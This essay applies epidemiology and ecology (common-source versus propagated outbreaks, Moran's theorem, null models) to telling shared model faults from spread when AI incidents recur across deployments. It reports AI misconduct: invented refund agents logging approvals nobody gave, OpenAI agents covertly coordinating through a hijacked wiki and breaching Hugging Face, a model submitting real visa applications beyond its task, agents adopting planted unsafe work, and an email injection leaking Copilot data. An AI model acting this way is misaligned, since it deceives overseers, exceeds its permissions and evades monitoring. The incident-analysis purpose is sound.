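# Telling shared causes from spread when AI incidents recur across deployments

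## The question and what epidemiology lends it

The same AI failure can turn up in many places at once for two reasons. Many companies build on the same few trained models, so one defect in a model can surface in all of their products. People and software also carry prompts, files and instructions from one product to another, and a failure can spread with them. Epidemiologists face a similar problem. When outbreaks in different cities rise together, travellers may have carried the infection, or the same season may have set off each outbreak separately.

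In an invented case, six retailers each run an AI agent that handles refunds. Within two weeks, all six report that their agent paid a refund above its limit after writing in its log that a manager had approved it, when no manager had. All six agents run on the same model, and the vendor released a new version four days before the first report. But the retailers also hire the same contractor to maintain their agents' instruction files, and customers have been swapping refund tips on a public forum.

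Perhaps the new version tends to fill in missing approvals, and each agent failed on its own. Or perhaps one agent failed first, and the other five picked up the trick from the contractor's file or the forum. The six reports could look much the same either way.

The remedies differ, though. If the fault is in the model, the vendor has to fix it, and deleting the contractor's file would leave a seventh retailer just as exposed. If the trick is spreading, someone has to block the channel, and waiting for the vendor gives it more time to spread. Even a good fix may reach only some deployments. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of security in AI applications, gives the example of shared code, where an application that imports a library can get the fix with its next update, while one whose developers pasted in a code example may keep the flaw.

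The CDC, the US public-health agency, distinguishes common-source from propagated outbreaks in its epidemiology textbook. In a common-source outbreak, everyone falls ill from the same source, such as green onions at one restaurant. In a propagated outbreak, one person infects another. The timing of cases gives a first hint of which kind it is. According to a CDC training lesson, a brief exposure to one source makes cases climb quickly and fall gradually, mostly within one incubation period (the time from exposure to illness). Person-to-person spread tends to produce successively taller peaks, one incubation period apart. Real curves rarely fit either shape exactly, according to the same lesson.

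Comparing many places is harder, and ecologists have probably thought about it most. Liebhold, Koenig and Bjørnstad (2004), in *Spatial Synchrony in Population Dynamics*, reviewed cases from laboratory protozoa to Canadian lynx. They concluded that movement between populations, shared weather, and interactions with other species can all leave nearly identical patterns. In models, exchanging just a few individuals each generation can synchronize two populations. The statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1953 that a small random disturbance common to both can do the same, so strong agreement between places is not evidence of much movement between them.

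### Terms and correspondences

A *base model* is a trained model that several companies build on. A *deployment* is one installation or use of an AI system, with its own operator, users and settings, so the refund cluster has one base model and six deployments. A *shared dependency* is something that several deployments rely on and that can make each of them fail even if they have no contact with each other. The base model is the main example, but a common code library also counts.

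*Transmission* is the passing of an exploit, instruction or behaviour from one deployment to another, by people, agents or files. *Common forcing* is an outside driver that acts on many places at once, such as winter for influenza or a model update for the refund agents. A less clear case is an attacker who sends the same prompt to all six retailers on one morning. This counts as common forcing because the prompt did not pass from one retailer to another, though blocking the attacker may be the quickest remedy.

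*Synchrony* is the degree to which counts in different places rise and fall together, whatever the cause. A *metapopulation* is a set of separate populations with movement between them, and *coupling* is how strongly cases in one place cause cases in another. Coupling between cities depends on how many people travel, while coupling between the retailers might depend on how often the contractor reuses a file.

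A *seed* is a case that arose without being copied from another case. *Susceptibility* is the chance that a deployment or agent adopts the behaviour once exposed to it. With these terms, we can restate the original question more precisely by asking how many of the six failures are seeds. All six are if the model update alone caused them, but only one may be if the trick started at one retailer and spread to the others.

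| Outbreaks in cities | AI incidents | In the refund cluster |
|---|---|---|
| City | Deployment | One retailer's refund agent |
| Traveller | Carrier: a user, operator, agent or file | The contractor's instruction file, or a customer with a tip |
| Season | Model release or change in use | The vendor's new version, or a holiday rush of returns |
| Infection | Adopted behaviour | Paying out on an approval that nobody gave |

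### Where the correspondence fails

A deployment can change its model overnight, while a city's inhabitants are mostly the same from one week to the next. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers set a deployment to move automatically to each new default version. It gives at least two weeks' notice, so an investigator can often look up the date. Other changes are easier to miss. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, described an update to Microsoft's model router, a service that picks a model for each request. Customers on the default settings gained two models they had never evaluated and lost four they may have been using, without a new deployment or version number.

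Staggered updates make a shared cause especially hard to tell from spread. When a model version is retired, Microsoft upgrades the affected deployments region by region. If the replacement has a fault, incidents could appear in one region after another even though nothing passes between the deployments. On a map this would look like the travelling waves that Liebhold and colleagues describe for measles, which moved outward from big cities at about 5 km a week. An investigator who saw only the map would probably conclude, wrongly, that the failure was spreading.

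Contact between deployments can also be instantaneous. In the CDC textbook's measles example, the peaks in cases come about 11 days apart, in line with the disease's incubation period. An instruction file has no fixed delay like this, since it can reach a hundred agents in a second and take effect immediately, or sit unread in a folder for a month. So a burst of simultaneous reports does not rule out transmission between deployments, although in a food-poisoning investigation it would point to a shared meal.

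On the other hand, carriers of AI failures often leave text, whereas people with influenza seldom leave a record of whom they infected. A prompt, forum post or instruction file may survive with its exact wording, including odd phrases and typos, and an investigator can search for the same wording in another company's logs. This is the one way the AI investigator may be better off than the epidemiologist, provided the companies kept the logs and will share them.

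Immunity also works differently in AI agents. According to the CDC textbook, person-to-person epidemics usually wane after a few generations because too few susceptible people remain or because control measures take effect. An AI agent that rejects a bad instruction today may have no memory of it tomorrow, and its underlying model hasn't changed. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat unsafe behaviour among agents as an epidemic but do not assume durable immunity after recovery. A wave of AI incidents therefore won't necessarily end on its own. It can also end far more abruptly than a measles epidemic if the vendor ships a fix that protects every deployment on the same day.

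### Shared faults, and the trouble with "propagate"

A shared fault is a reasonable first suspicion because so many products run on the same models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list reliance on a small number of models as a source of single points of failure in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Those models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. When one model powers many applications, they write, "faults in that model can propagate across all applications that depend on it". Repairs after release are difficult because they disrupt operations.

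Separately developed models may also share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance if the questions had only a few possible answers. Still, two deployments on different base models do not provide fully independent evidence. Deployments on the same model are even less independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that same-model agents failed together even with no channel between them.

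The word "propagate" is confusing here because it is used for both shared causes and spread. In the sentence from Bengio and colleagues, each application gets the fault from the model below it, not from another application. The CDC, by contrast, calls an outbreak "propagated" when it passes from person to person with no common source. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the word for reuse, reporting that one vulnerable model had "propagated" into 82 hosted applications and 24 fine-tuned descendants on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, puts both shared models and data flows under "cross-system propagation".

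Reid and colleagues come closest to separating the mechanisms. They describe propagation as information travelling along the links between agents, but they also include a "structural" pathway, in which agents with the same model agree on a wrong answer because their errors coincide. When the term covers both, a reader who learns that a failure propagated to six companies can't tell whether it passed between them or arose separately in each.

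### The mixed case

A single failure can require both a shared model and a travelling exploit, although we have treated them so far as alternatives. Suppose the new version of the refund model almost never invents a manager's approval unprompted, but readily follows an instruction file telling it to assume that approval exists. The shared model makes all six agents susceptible, but the contractor still has to bring them the file.

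Epidemiologists also speak of mixed epidemics, but they usually mean that a common source causes the first cases and contact causes the later ones. The CDC textbook describes an outbreak of shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection, among 3,000 women at a music festival. The attendees had a common source, and many developed symptoms only after going home. Over the next few weeks, several state health departments found further generations of cases that had started with them. In the mixed AI case, by contrast, the shared model and the carrier both act in the same incident, so incidents cannot be sorted into those with a shared cause and those that spread.

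The best evidence that this matters comes from Wu and colleagues, who separate *originating* an unsafe strategy from *adopting* one that another agent supplies. Their work followed reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards in 2026. They ran 20 test scenarios on four model set-ups. On normal tasks, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a fragment of unfinished unsafe work and told the agent to continue it, the rate rose to 40–95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked directly for the same harmful result. Because the researchers planted these fragments themselves, the experiment measures agents' susceptibility to such material but doesn't estimate how often it circulates in ordinary use.

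The effect on the refund cluster can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an agent on the shared model has a 2% chance of failing without the contractor's file and a 60% chance after reading it, both within the ranges just given. Suppose also that an agent on another model, one far more resistant than any of the four set-ups in that experiment, has only a 5% chance of failing after reading the file. If all six agents use the shared model and read the file, the expected number of failures is 6 × 0.60 = 3.6.

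- Take away the file, and the expected number is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, a fall of about 97%.
- Keep the file but switch to the other model, and it is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, a fall of about 92%.

The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of the failures need both the file and the model. We can say how many failures a particular change would prevent, but there is no good way to say here what share was the model's fault.

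Reid and colleagues argue that a shared model can also make agents worse at catching errors passed to them by other agents, because agents with the same model tend to have the same blind spots.

Research on training measures more cleanly how much a common model helps a trait pass across, though the trait travels through training data rather than a live message. In *subliminal learning*, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as for owls, generates strings of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers picks up the preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this happened only when teacher and student shared a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it sometimes happened without a shared model. They counted the runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher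 and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, compared with 14% across different architectures. Among the runs that passed, the median increase in preference was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and only 2.5 across architectures. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But sharing a model evidently can make a student much more susceptible, even though it isn't strictly necessary.

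The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system, provides similar evidence outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them there was no list. A common weakness may well have made all four agents too trusting, but it could hardly have led models from two companies to search independently for the same imaginary list.

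## Assembling comparable incident records

To work out how many of the six refund failures were seeds, an investigator needs comparable records from every retailer, but the retailers probably won't have kept them. One may log every step its agent takes, while another may know only that last month's refund totals are wrong. Mistakes in reconciling such records are hard to spot later because they can produce the same patterns the investigator is looking for.

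### Defining a case

A case definition is a rule for deciding which events count. "The agent made a refund error" would be too broad here, since it includes postage and currency mistakes. A better rule would count only cases where the agent paid a refund above its limit after logging a manager's approval that no manager had given. Someone at each retailer can check both parts.

Without a narrow rule for grouping incidents, car accidents with different causes can look like one recurring fault. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, draws on seven years of running a public catalogue of AI harms, compiled mostly from news stories. The catalogue has several accidents involving the same vehicle models. One car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misidentified a stop sign, but reports of such accidents often lack the technical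 detail needed to distinguish the faults.

The same editors call an incident a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, does similar harm and involves the same AI systems. That definition works for a catalogue, but it would be circular here because the cause is what the investigator is trying to find out. And if every case must involve the same system, every case will share a base model by definition. It is safer to define a case by what the agent did and to record the model separately. If an agent on another vendor's model also starts inventing approvals, the first vendor's update can't have caused that failure, but a definition tied to the model would have excluded this evidence.

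Some cases will be doubtful. One of the classification schemes that Paeth and colleagues describe marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential", and the refund investigator can make a similar distinction. A case is confirmed if the log survives and the manager denies approving the refund, and probable if the payment exists but the log is gone. The investigator should then run the analysis with and without the probable cases. The definition also has to stay the same, or be reapplied to every case if it changes. Otherwise, loosening it in the second week will raise that week's count.

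### Choosing the unit

The number of incidents in a record depends on what is counted as one incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. These are 20 cases if counted by submission but only one if counted by company.

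The deployment is usually the right unit to count when separating shared causes from spread. Sessions within a deployment share an instruction file and settings, so forty bad refunds at one retailer in an afternoon may all have a single origin. If the investigator counted sessions, that retailer would outweigh the other five. Counting companies, however, would hide a trick that passed from a retailer's web agent to its telephone agent. A table with one row per deployment can still record the company and the number of failed sessions in separate columns. Where agents within a deployment exchange messages, each agent needs a row as well.

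Some reporting rules group incidents before anyone has investigated them. According to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, EU financial regulation makes firms combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, whereas the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 assess AI incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues favour grouping because many small harms can add up to a serious one. That is a good reason for a regulator deciding when to step in, but an investigator who merges six failures under "model update" on the first day has assumed a shared cause before testing for one. It is better to give each incident its own row and add a group label later.

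### Onset, detection and report

Each case needs at least three dates: when the agent first failed, when somebody noticed, and when somebody reported it. Suppose the refund cluster had the following dates, counted in days from the vendor's release of the new version.

| Retailer | Onset | Detection | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −23 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −9 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| D | −15 | 6 | 8 |
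| E | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| F | −2 | 8 | 10 |

Retailer A's report made the trade press on day 5, and the other five retailers then searched their own logs. The onsets are spread over 29 days, and four of them came before the new version existed. The update seems to be the cause only when the incidents are dated by report, because all six reports fall within a week, just after the release. Report dates also put the incidents in the wrong order. B reported before D, but D's agent failed six days before B's, so if either retailer got the trick from the other, B got it from D.

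Press attention and an editor's choice of what to search for can both create apparent clusters in real incident data. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, many of them about older events. Atherton had been searching news from Southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Four consecutive records, 1456 to 1459, concern fake or manipulated videos of Croatian public figures, one from 2023 and the others from August, September and October 2024. On a chart by date of entry, they would look like a Croatian outbreak in spring 2026. One person's searches can strongly affect this database, because its *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and anonymous contributors, in second place, with 156.

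The onset date is the most useful date in an incident record and usually the least certain. In 2026, OpenAI agents used DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. The technology site tbreak reported that the researchers who discovered this dated the first attempted edit to 11 May and the first successful one to 24 May. Either could count as the onset, depending on whether the case definition includes failed attempts. The story broke on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful edit, when Willison (2026) wrote *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Within a week, one of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period in their original report.

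An investigation's scope can also exclude an incident's onset. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the review couldn't rule out an earlier start. It is therefore more honest to record an onset as "no later than 24 May" than as a single day.

### Counting the runs at risk

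A count of failures means little without the number of sessions in which the agent could have failed. Suppose a model invents an approval in 10 of every million refund sessions, and its use doubles each week, from 1 million sessions to 2, 4 and then 8 million. The weekly failure counts will be 10, 20, 40 and 80. This looks like the early growth of an epidemic, though nothing has spread between deployments and the model has not got worse. Dividing each week's failures by its sessions shows that the rate stayed at 10 per million.

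Popularity distorts comparisons between models in the same way. If one model has 50 failures in 5 million sessions and another has 4 in 200,000, the first has over twelve times as many failures but half the failure rate.

Deployments with no failures belong in the table too, because incident reports alone can't show how common a shared factor is among them. Suppose 240 retailers run the new version, and all six that failed use the same contractor. If the contractor has only eight clients among the 240, then six of eight clients failed and none of the other 232 retailers did, so the contractor's file is a likely cause. But if the contractor has 230 clients, only 2.6% of them failed. At that rate we would expect about 0.26 failures among the ten other retailers, so finding none there is almost no evidence that the file caused the failures.

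A retailer may report no failures because nobody has looked, so the table should show whether anyone searched the logs, and for which dates. Near misses are also worth recording, because estimating susceptibility requires counting agents that were exposed but did not become cases, such as one that read the contractor's file and refused to act on it.

Companies occasionally publish rates. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. These rates don't show which product has the bigger problem, because one counts users, the other counts conversations, and the two companies were looking for slightly different things.

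### Versions, tools and contacts

The remaining columns cover what the deployments had in common. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs to explain why an agent failed. It recommends that every incident report give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the agent's tools with their versions. It also recommends that developers keep complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs and a change log for every new version, and share these with investigators on request.

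Two incidents from 2025 show why a record needs more than the model's name. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. Its name stayed the same, so an investigator couldn't connect the behaviour to the update using a record without a version or date. The following month, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after someone changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Recording the model version would not have helped there. Investigators need the date each deployment received each change, which may be well after the vendor's release date.

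Even a well-publicised incident can remain only partly explained without the logs. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omit the information needed to determine how and why Copilot followed the instructions.

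Logs also expire. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. If 103 days passed between an incident's onset and its publication, a 30-day limit would leave no logs from the first two months. Before finishing the case definition, a sensible investigator therefore asks companies to preserve their logs.

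Ezell and colleagues designed their list to explain individual incidents, so it does not include the number of comparable runs that went well. It also has no separate entry for contacts between deployments, although a complete log of what an agent read would reveal many of them. The refund investigator has to ask who maintains the instruction files, which forums the staff use, and which outside documents the agent can open. The investigator should ask retailers without a failure the same questions. Otherwise, contacts will seem more common among the cases, because a company that has just lost money will search its memory harder and nobody will have asked the others.

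### One episode in two public databases

The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage, and at least three of its entries concern DSEWiki. One, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, dates the takeover to spring 2024. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, puts its start in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, since the takeover happened in 2026. Both entries mention more than 15,000 edits, so they fairly clearly describe the same event.

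The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* records more than 18,000 messages and also covers the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers who later found agents on other websites told Fortune that they believed those agents were a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers. Combining the episodes in one record suggests a link that an investigator would first have to establish.

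The Hugging Face breach also has its own entries. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), from 31 July, classes it as a "hazard", meaning that no harm had yet occurred, although the summary mentions unauthorised access to companies' systems. A week later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) classed it as an "incident". Someone who downloaded only incidents would miss the earlier entry, but downloading both categories would mean counting the breach at least twice.

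Much of this follows from how the monitor works. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes each summary from three news articles, and the OECD does not independently verify the information in them. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", so a story that develops over weeks will tend to produce duplicates. The methodology doesn't explain the wrong years. Perhaps some articles gave only the month, and the language model filled in the year incorrectly.

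Anyone who trusted these entries would find wiki takeovers in 2023 and 2024, and might conclude that the fault had persisted through several generations of models. It is tedious but simple to go back to the original reports, correct the dates, and merge entries that describe the same event.

The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, did much better. Its *DSEWiki* page has a single record, number 1668, with three reports attached. The record's date, 24 May 2026, matches the first successful edit. The description is also more careful, attributing the edits to agents "apparently linked to OpenAI". But it includes no model name or version, and no indication of how many agents had the same task and never touched a wiki.

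Those gaps are typical. Ezell and colleagues point out that both databases depend on public information and lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The databases are useful for finding candidate cases and seeing which kinds of harm make the news. Paeth and colleagues note that some facts will remain unknown even where reporting is compulsory, because logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Every column therefore needs to allow "unknown" as an answer distinct from "no".

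### What companies have to report

The most relevant rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission (2025). The code is voluntary, and its incident rules cover only models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, the model version involved and a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs used. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days of the company learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. The root-cause analysis can come up to 60 days after the incident is resolved, so early reports may identify the model but not the cause.

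The code does not require companies to report how many sessions ran without trouble. It also lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, so there may be fewer reports than incidents. Counting reports can also overstate the number of incidents, because one incident can lead to an initial report, several updates and a final report. The law firm act legal suggests in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's template for these reports has no clear field for distinguishing initial reports, updates and final reports.

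Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring. The draft form for these, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is better on dates, with separate boxes for when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the company realised it had to report it, and when it did so. It has boxes for the software version and the number of users affected, but none for the number of systems in use. A box marked "Model" sits beside the catalogue number and seems to mean the model of the product, so a company could fill in every box without revealing whose base model its product runs on. Few such reports are likely to exist soon, since many of the high-risk obligations now start in December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

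The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that an official is now designing the process. California already has a reporting law, but its officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. An incident as small as six overpaid refunds would therefore not have to be reported under that law either.

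Even when a company reports an incident, outsiders may learn little. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. TNW also notes that outside researchers found the activity, which all existing monitoring had missed.

No published study appears to have fitted rival shared-cause and spread models to public AI incident records. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of criteria to ten documented incidents, and one criterion groups incidents with a common root cause. But they wanted to see which incidents would trigger an international response, and did not test whether anything had passed from one system to another. The public records can hardly support such a test, since they rarely identify the model version and almost never include the deployments where nothing went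 wrong. For the refund cluster, the vendor would have to supply the list of customers and their update dates, and the retailers would have to supply the remaining data.

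## The null model: shared causes without spread

Once the records are in order, the investigator needs a *null model* to show what they would look like if nothing had passed between the deployments. In this model, shared causes act on every deployment, but no deployment affects another. If it often produces clusters like the observed one, spread is not needed to explain that cluster. Ecologists have a simple version that can be solved exactly.

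### Moran's theorem

Take two populations of the same animal on separate islands. Let x(t) be how far the first population is above or below its usual size in year t, and y(t) the same for the second. Each keeps a fraction a of last year's deviation and then receives a random shock from the weather:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + e(t)

y(t+1) = a y(t) + f(t)

The fraction a lies between −1 and 1. The shocks e and f average zero, have the same variance s², and are unrelated from one year to the next. Within a year, their correlation is r. No animal crosses the water.

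Squaring either population's equation and averaging gives its variance V. This year's shock is independent of earlier years, so the cross term averages to zero, leaving V = a²V + s², or V = s²/(1 − a²). Multiplying the two populations' equations together and averaging gives their covariance, C = a²C + r s², or C = r s²/(1 − a²). The correlation between the populations is therefore C/V = r, the same as the correlation between the weather on the two islands.

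According to *The Moran effect* (2012), by Lund University's Theoretical Population Ecology and Evolution Group, Moran stated this theorem in his 1953 paper on Canadian lynx without really proving it. It attracted little notice until the ecologist Tomoo Royama revived and named it in the 1980s. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are linear, that both populations follow the same equation, that the shocks have the same pattern over time, and that no individuals move between the populations.

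The second assumption is the one most likely to fail for AI deployments. Suppose the second population keeps a different fraction, b. The same steps now give variances of s²/(1 − a²) and s²/(1 − b²) and a covariance of r s²/(1 − ab), so the correlation is

r × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) / (1 − ab)

With r = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the square root is √(0.19 × 0.91) ≈ 0.416. Dividing by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 gives about 0.57, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a correlation of about 0.46 between the populations, well below the 0.8 between their shocks. Two years after a shock, 81% of its effect remains in the first population and 9% in the second, so the first is mostly responding to old weather that barely affects the second. A refund agent that saves notes from past sessions and one that starts afresh each morning might differ in much the same way.

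Hugueny (2006), in *Spatial synchrony in population fluctuations*, split synchrony into these two factors, the correlation of the shocks and a "demographic component" (0.57 in the example). Using published data, Hugueny found that differences in local dynamics may account for a substantial part of the variation in synchrony among pairs of populations. *Integrating Theory and Experiment to Explain the Breakdown of Population Synchrony* (2016) similarly reports that synchrony between microbial populations depended on how the species grew and interacted as well as on the disturbances. The microbes were kept in pairs of reactors with the same feed and correlated disturbances.

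Weak synchrony doesn't rule out a strong shared cause. Liebhold and colleagues report that nonlinear dynamics often reduce synchrony below the level Moran predicted, though dynamics that make populations cycle more regularly can increase it.

Subtracting the synchrony due to shared causes from the total doesn't give the amount due to spread, because the two effects don't simply add up. Liebhold and colleagues cite a modelling study in which movement and shared shocks together produced less synchrony than the sum of what each would produce alone. An investigator therefore has to model the shared causes and compare whole patterns. *Analysing the Moran effect and dispersal* (Ripa, 2000) offers some support for starting with the shared causes. In Ripa's model, the correlation of the environment always sets the "base level", and movement adds much only when the local populations are close to unstable.

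### How a season lines up epidemics

Epidemics need a slightly different null model, because cases cause further cases inside each city. The model includes spread within a city and excludes only infection between cities. Similarly, the AI version would allow a bad note in one agent's memory to cause several failures at the same retailer.

Suppose that a person with influenza would infect R(t) others if nobody were immune, where

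R(t) = 1.7 × (1 + 0.18 cos 2πt)

and t is the time in years since midwinter. R is then about 2.0 in midwinter and 1.4 in midsummer. If 60% of a city's people are susceptible, each case causes about 1.2 more in midwinter and 0.84 in midsummer. Ten rounds of infection at 1.2 multiply the cases about sixfold, if we ignore the immunity that builds up meanwhile, while ten rounds at 0.84 cut them by more than 80%. Two cities that exchange nobody will therefore both have their epidemics in the cold months, provided that a few infections survive the summer in each.

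The outbreaks needn't start together. With these numbers, influenza cases begin to grow in early autumn in a city where 60% of people are susceptible, and about four weeks later in a city where 55% are. On a map, it would look as if travellers had taken a month to bring influenza from one city to the other.

Absolute humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, is a likely driver of the seasonal cycle in real influenza. Shaman, Pitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Absolute Humidity and the Seasonal Onset of Influenza in the Continental US*, found that the winter rise in influenza deaths tended to follow weeks of unusually dry air. When they varied the transmission rate in an epidemic model using only observed humidity, the model reproduced the seasonal cycle in deaths. Humidity is therefore sufficient to produce the cycle, although another seasonal factor might be too.

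Seasonal synchrony is also common outside infectious disease. *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long‐Term Data* (Reuman, Walter and colleagues, 2025) includes among its examples of synchrony dengue, which can spread between the 72 Thai provinces covered, and car-crash deaths in 41 US states, which don't spread from state to state.

### Expected failures in an AI deployment

For AI incidents, the simplest null model multiplies exposure by a failure rate:

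expected cases = sessions run × failure rate of that model version at that date

The investigator calculates this separately for each deployment and each day or week. If a deployment ran two versions in one week, the investigator uses a separate rate for each version's sessions. The formula includes the date because a rate can change while the version's name stays the same.

In an invented example, two deployments have no contact with each other. The larger runs 500,000 sessions a week and the smaller 50,000. An update reaches both at the same time and raises the failure rate from 1 to 6 per 100,000 sessions.

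| Deployment | Sessions per week | Expected failures per week before | Expected failures per week after | Average wait for first failure after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 500,000 | 5 | 30 | 5.6 hours |
| Smaller | 50,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.3 days |

Both rates rise sixfold, but the larger deployment will probably fail first. If failures occur at random at these rates, the chance of that is 30/33, or about 91%. Someone reading the incident reports in order would see a failure at a big company, then one at a small company two days later, and might well suspect that the problem had spread from the big company to the small one. In many epidemic models, large cities also tend to have cases first, because the models assume that more people travel to and from them (*gravity coupling*). The order of the first cases is therefore weak evidence of spread here.

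The update also synchronizes the two weekly counts only partly. Over a record with equal numbers of weeks before and after the update, their correlation would be about 0.65, even though nothing else changed either rate. The smaller deployment has so few failures that chance accounts for much of its variation. If the investigator subtracts the expected number from each count, the remaining correlation should be about zero. A clear positive correlation would mean that something is missing from the model, which could be spread or another shared cause.

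The same formula applies to the refund cluster. Four of its six onsets came before the vendor released the new version, so the model has to use the old version's failure rate for them. If that rate was very low, the shared-cause explanation is weak for those four, and the later update doesn't strengthen it.

### What the model must contain

An update is only one of the things that can make unconnected deployments fail together. At a minimum, the null model needs these drivers:

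| Driver | How it lines up failures | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | Deployments move to a version with a different failure rate | The date each one switched |
| Silent update | The rate changes while the version name stays the same | Vendor change logs, including changes to system prompts and routing |
| Batch launched together | Agents started at the same hour reach the same difficult step at about the same time | Each agent's start time |
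| Identical tasks | Every agent meets the same obstacle, such as a form it can't load | The task, and its failure rate in other batches |
| Usage cycle | More sessions produce more failures | Sessions per hour or day |
| Shared tool | A payment service goes down or changes the format of its replies | Tool versions and outage times |

Batches are easy to overlook because they don't line up with obvious calendar events. Suppose an operator starts 200 agents on the same long task at 9 a.m., and the task tends to go wrong after about three hours. Failures will then cluster around noon. The cluster looks like contagion when plotted by clock time, but plotting failures by hours since launch shows the task's ordinary failure pattern.

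A shared tool can belong in either model. If its supplier changes it for everyone, it is a shared cause. If one agent can write something into it that another agent later reads, it also allows spread, which the null model must leave out. Similarly, in the refund cluster, a bad line in the contractor's instruction file is a shared cause if the contractor wrote it and sent it to all six retailers, but spread if the contractor copied it from the first retailer's file into the others'.

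The effects of these drivers can also multiply. If an update multiplies the failure rate by six during a holiday rush that triples the number of sessions, the expected number of failures rises 18-fold. An investigator who modelled the two separately and added the increases would expect an eightfold rise and wrongly treat the rest as unexplained. Reuman and colleagues describe a similar effect in ecology, where two environmental drivers can interact to produce more or less synchrony than they would without the interaction.

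Short records limit how well anyone can estimate a cycle. By the rule that Reuman and colleagues give, 28 daily counts contain information about fluctuations lasting from 2 to 28 days. A weekly cycle would appear four times in those counts, but a monthly billing cycle would appear only once, and nobody could tell it from a one-off outbreak using the counts alone. Usage data from earlier months would help, even if nobody was recording failures then.

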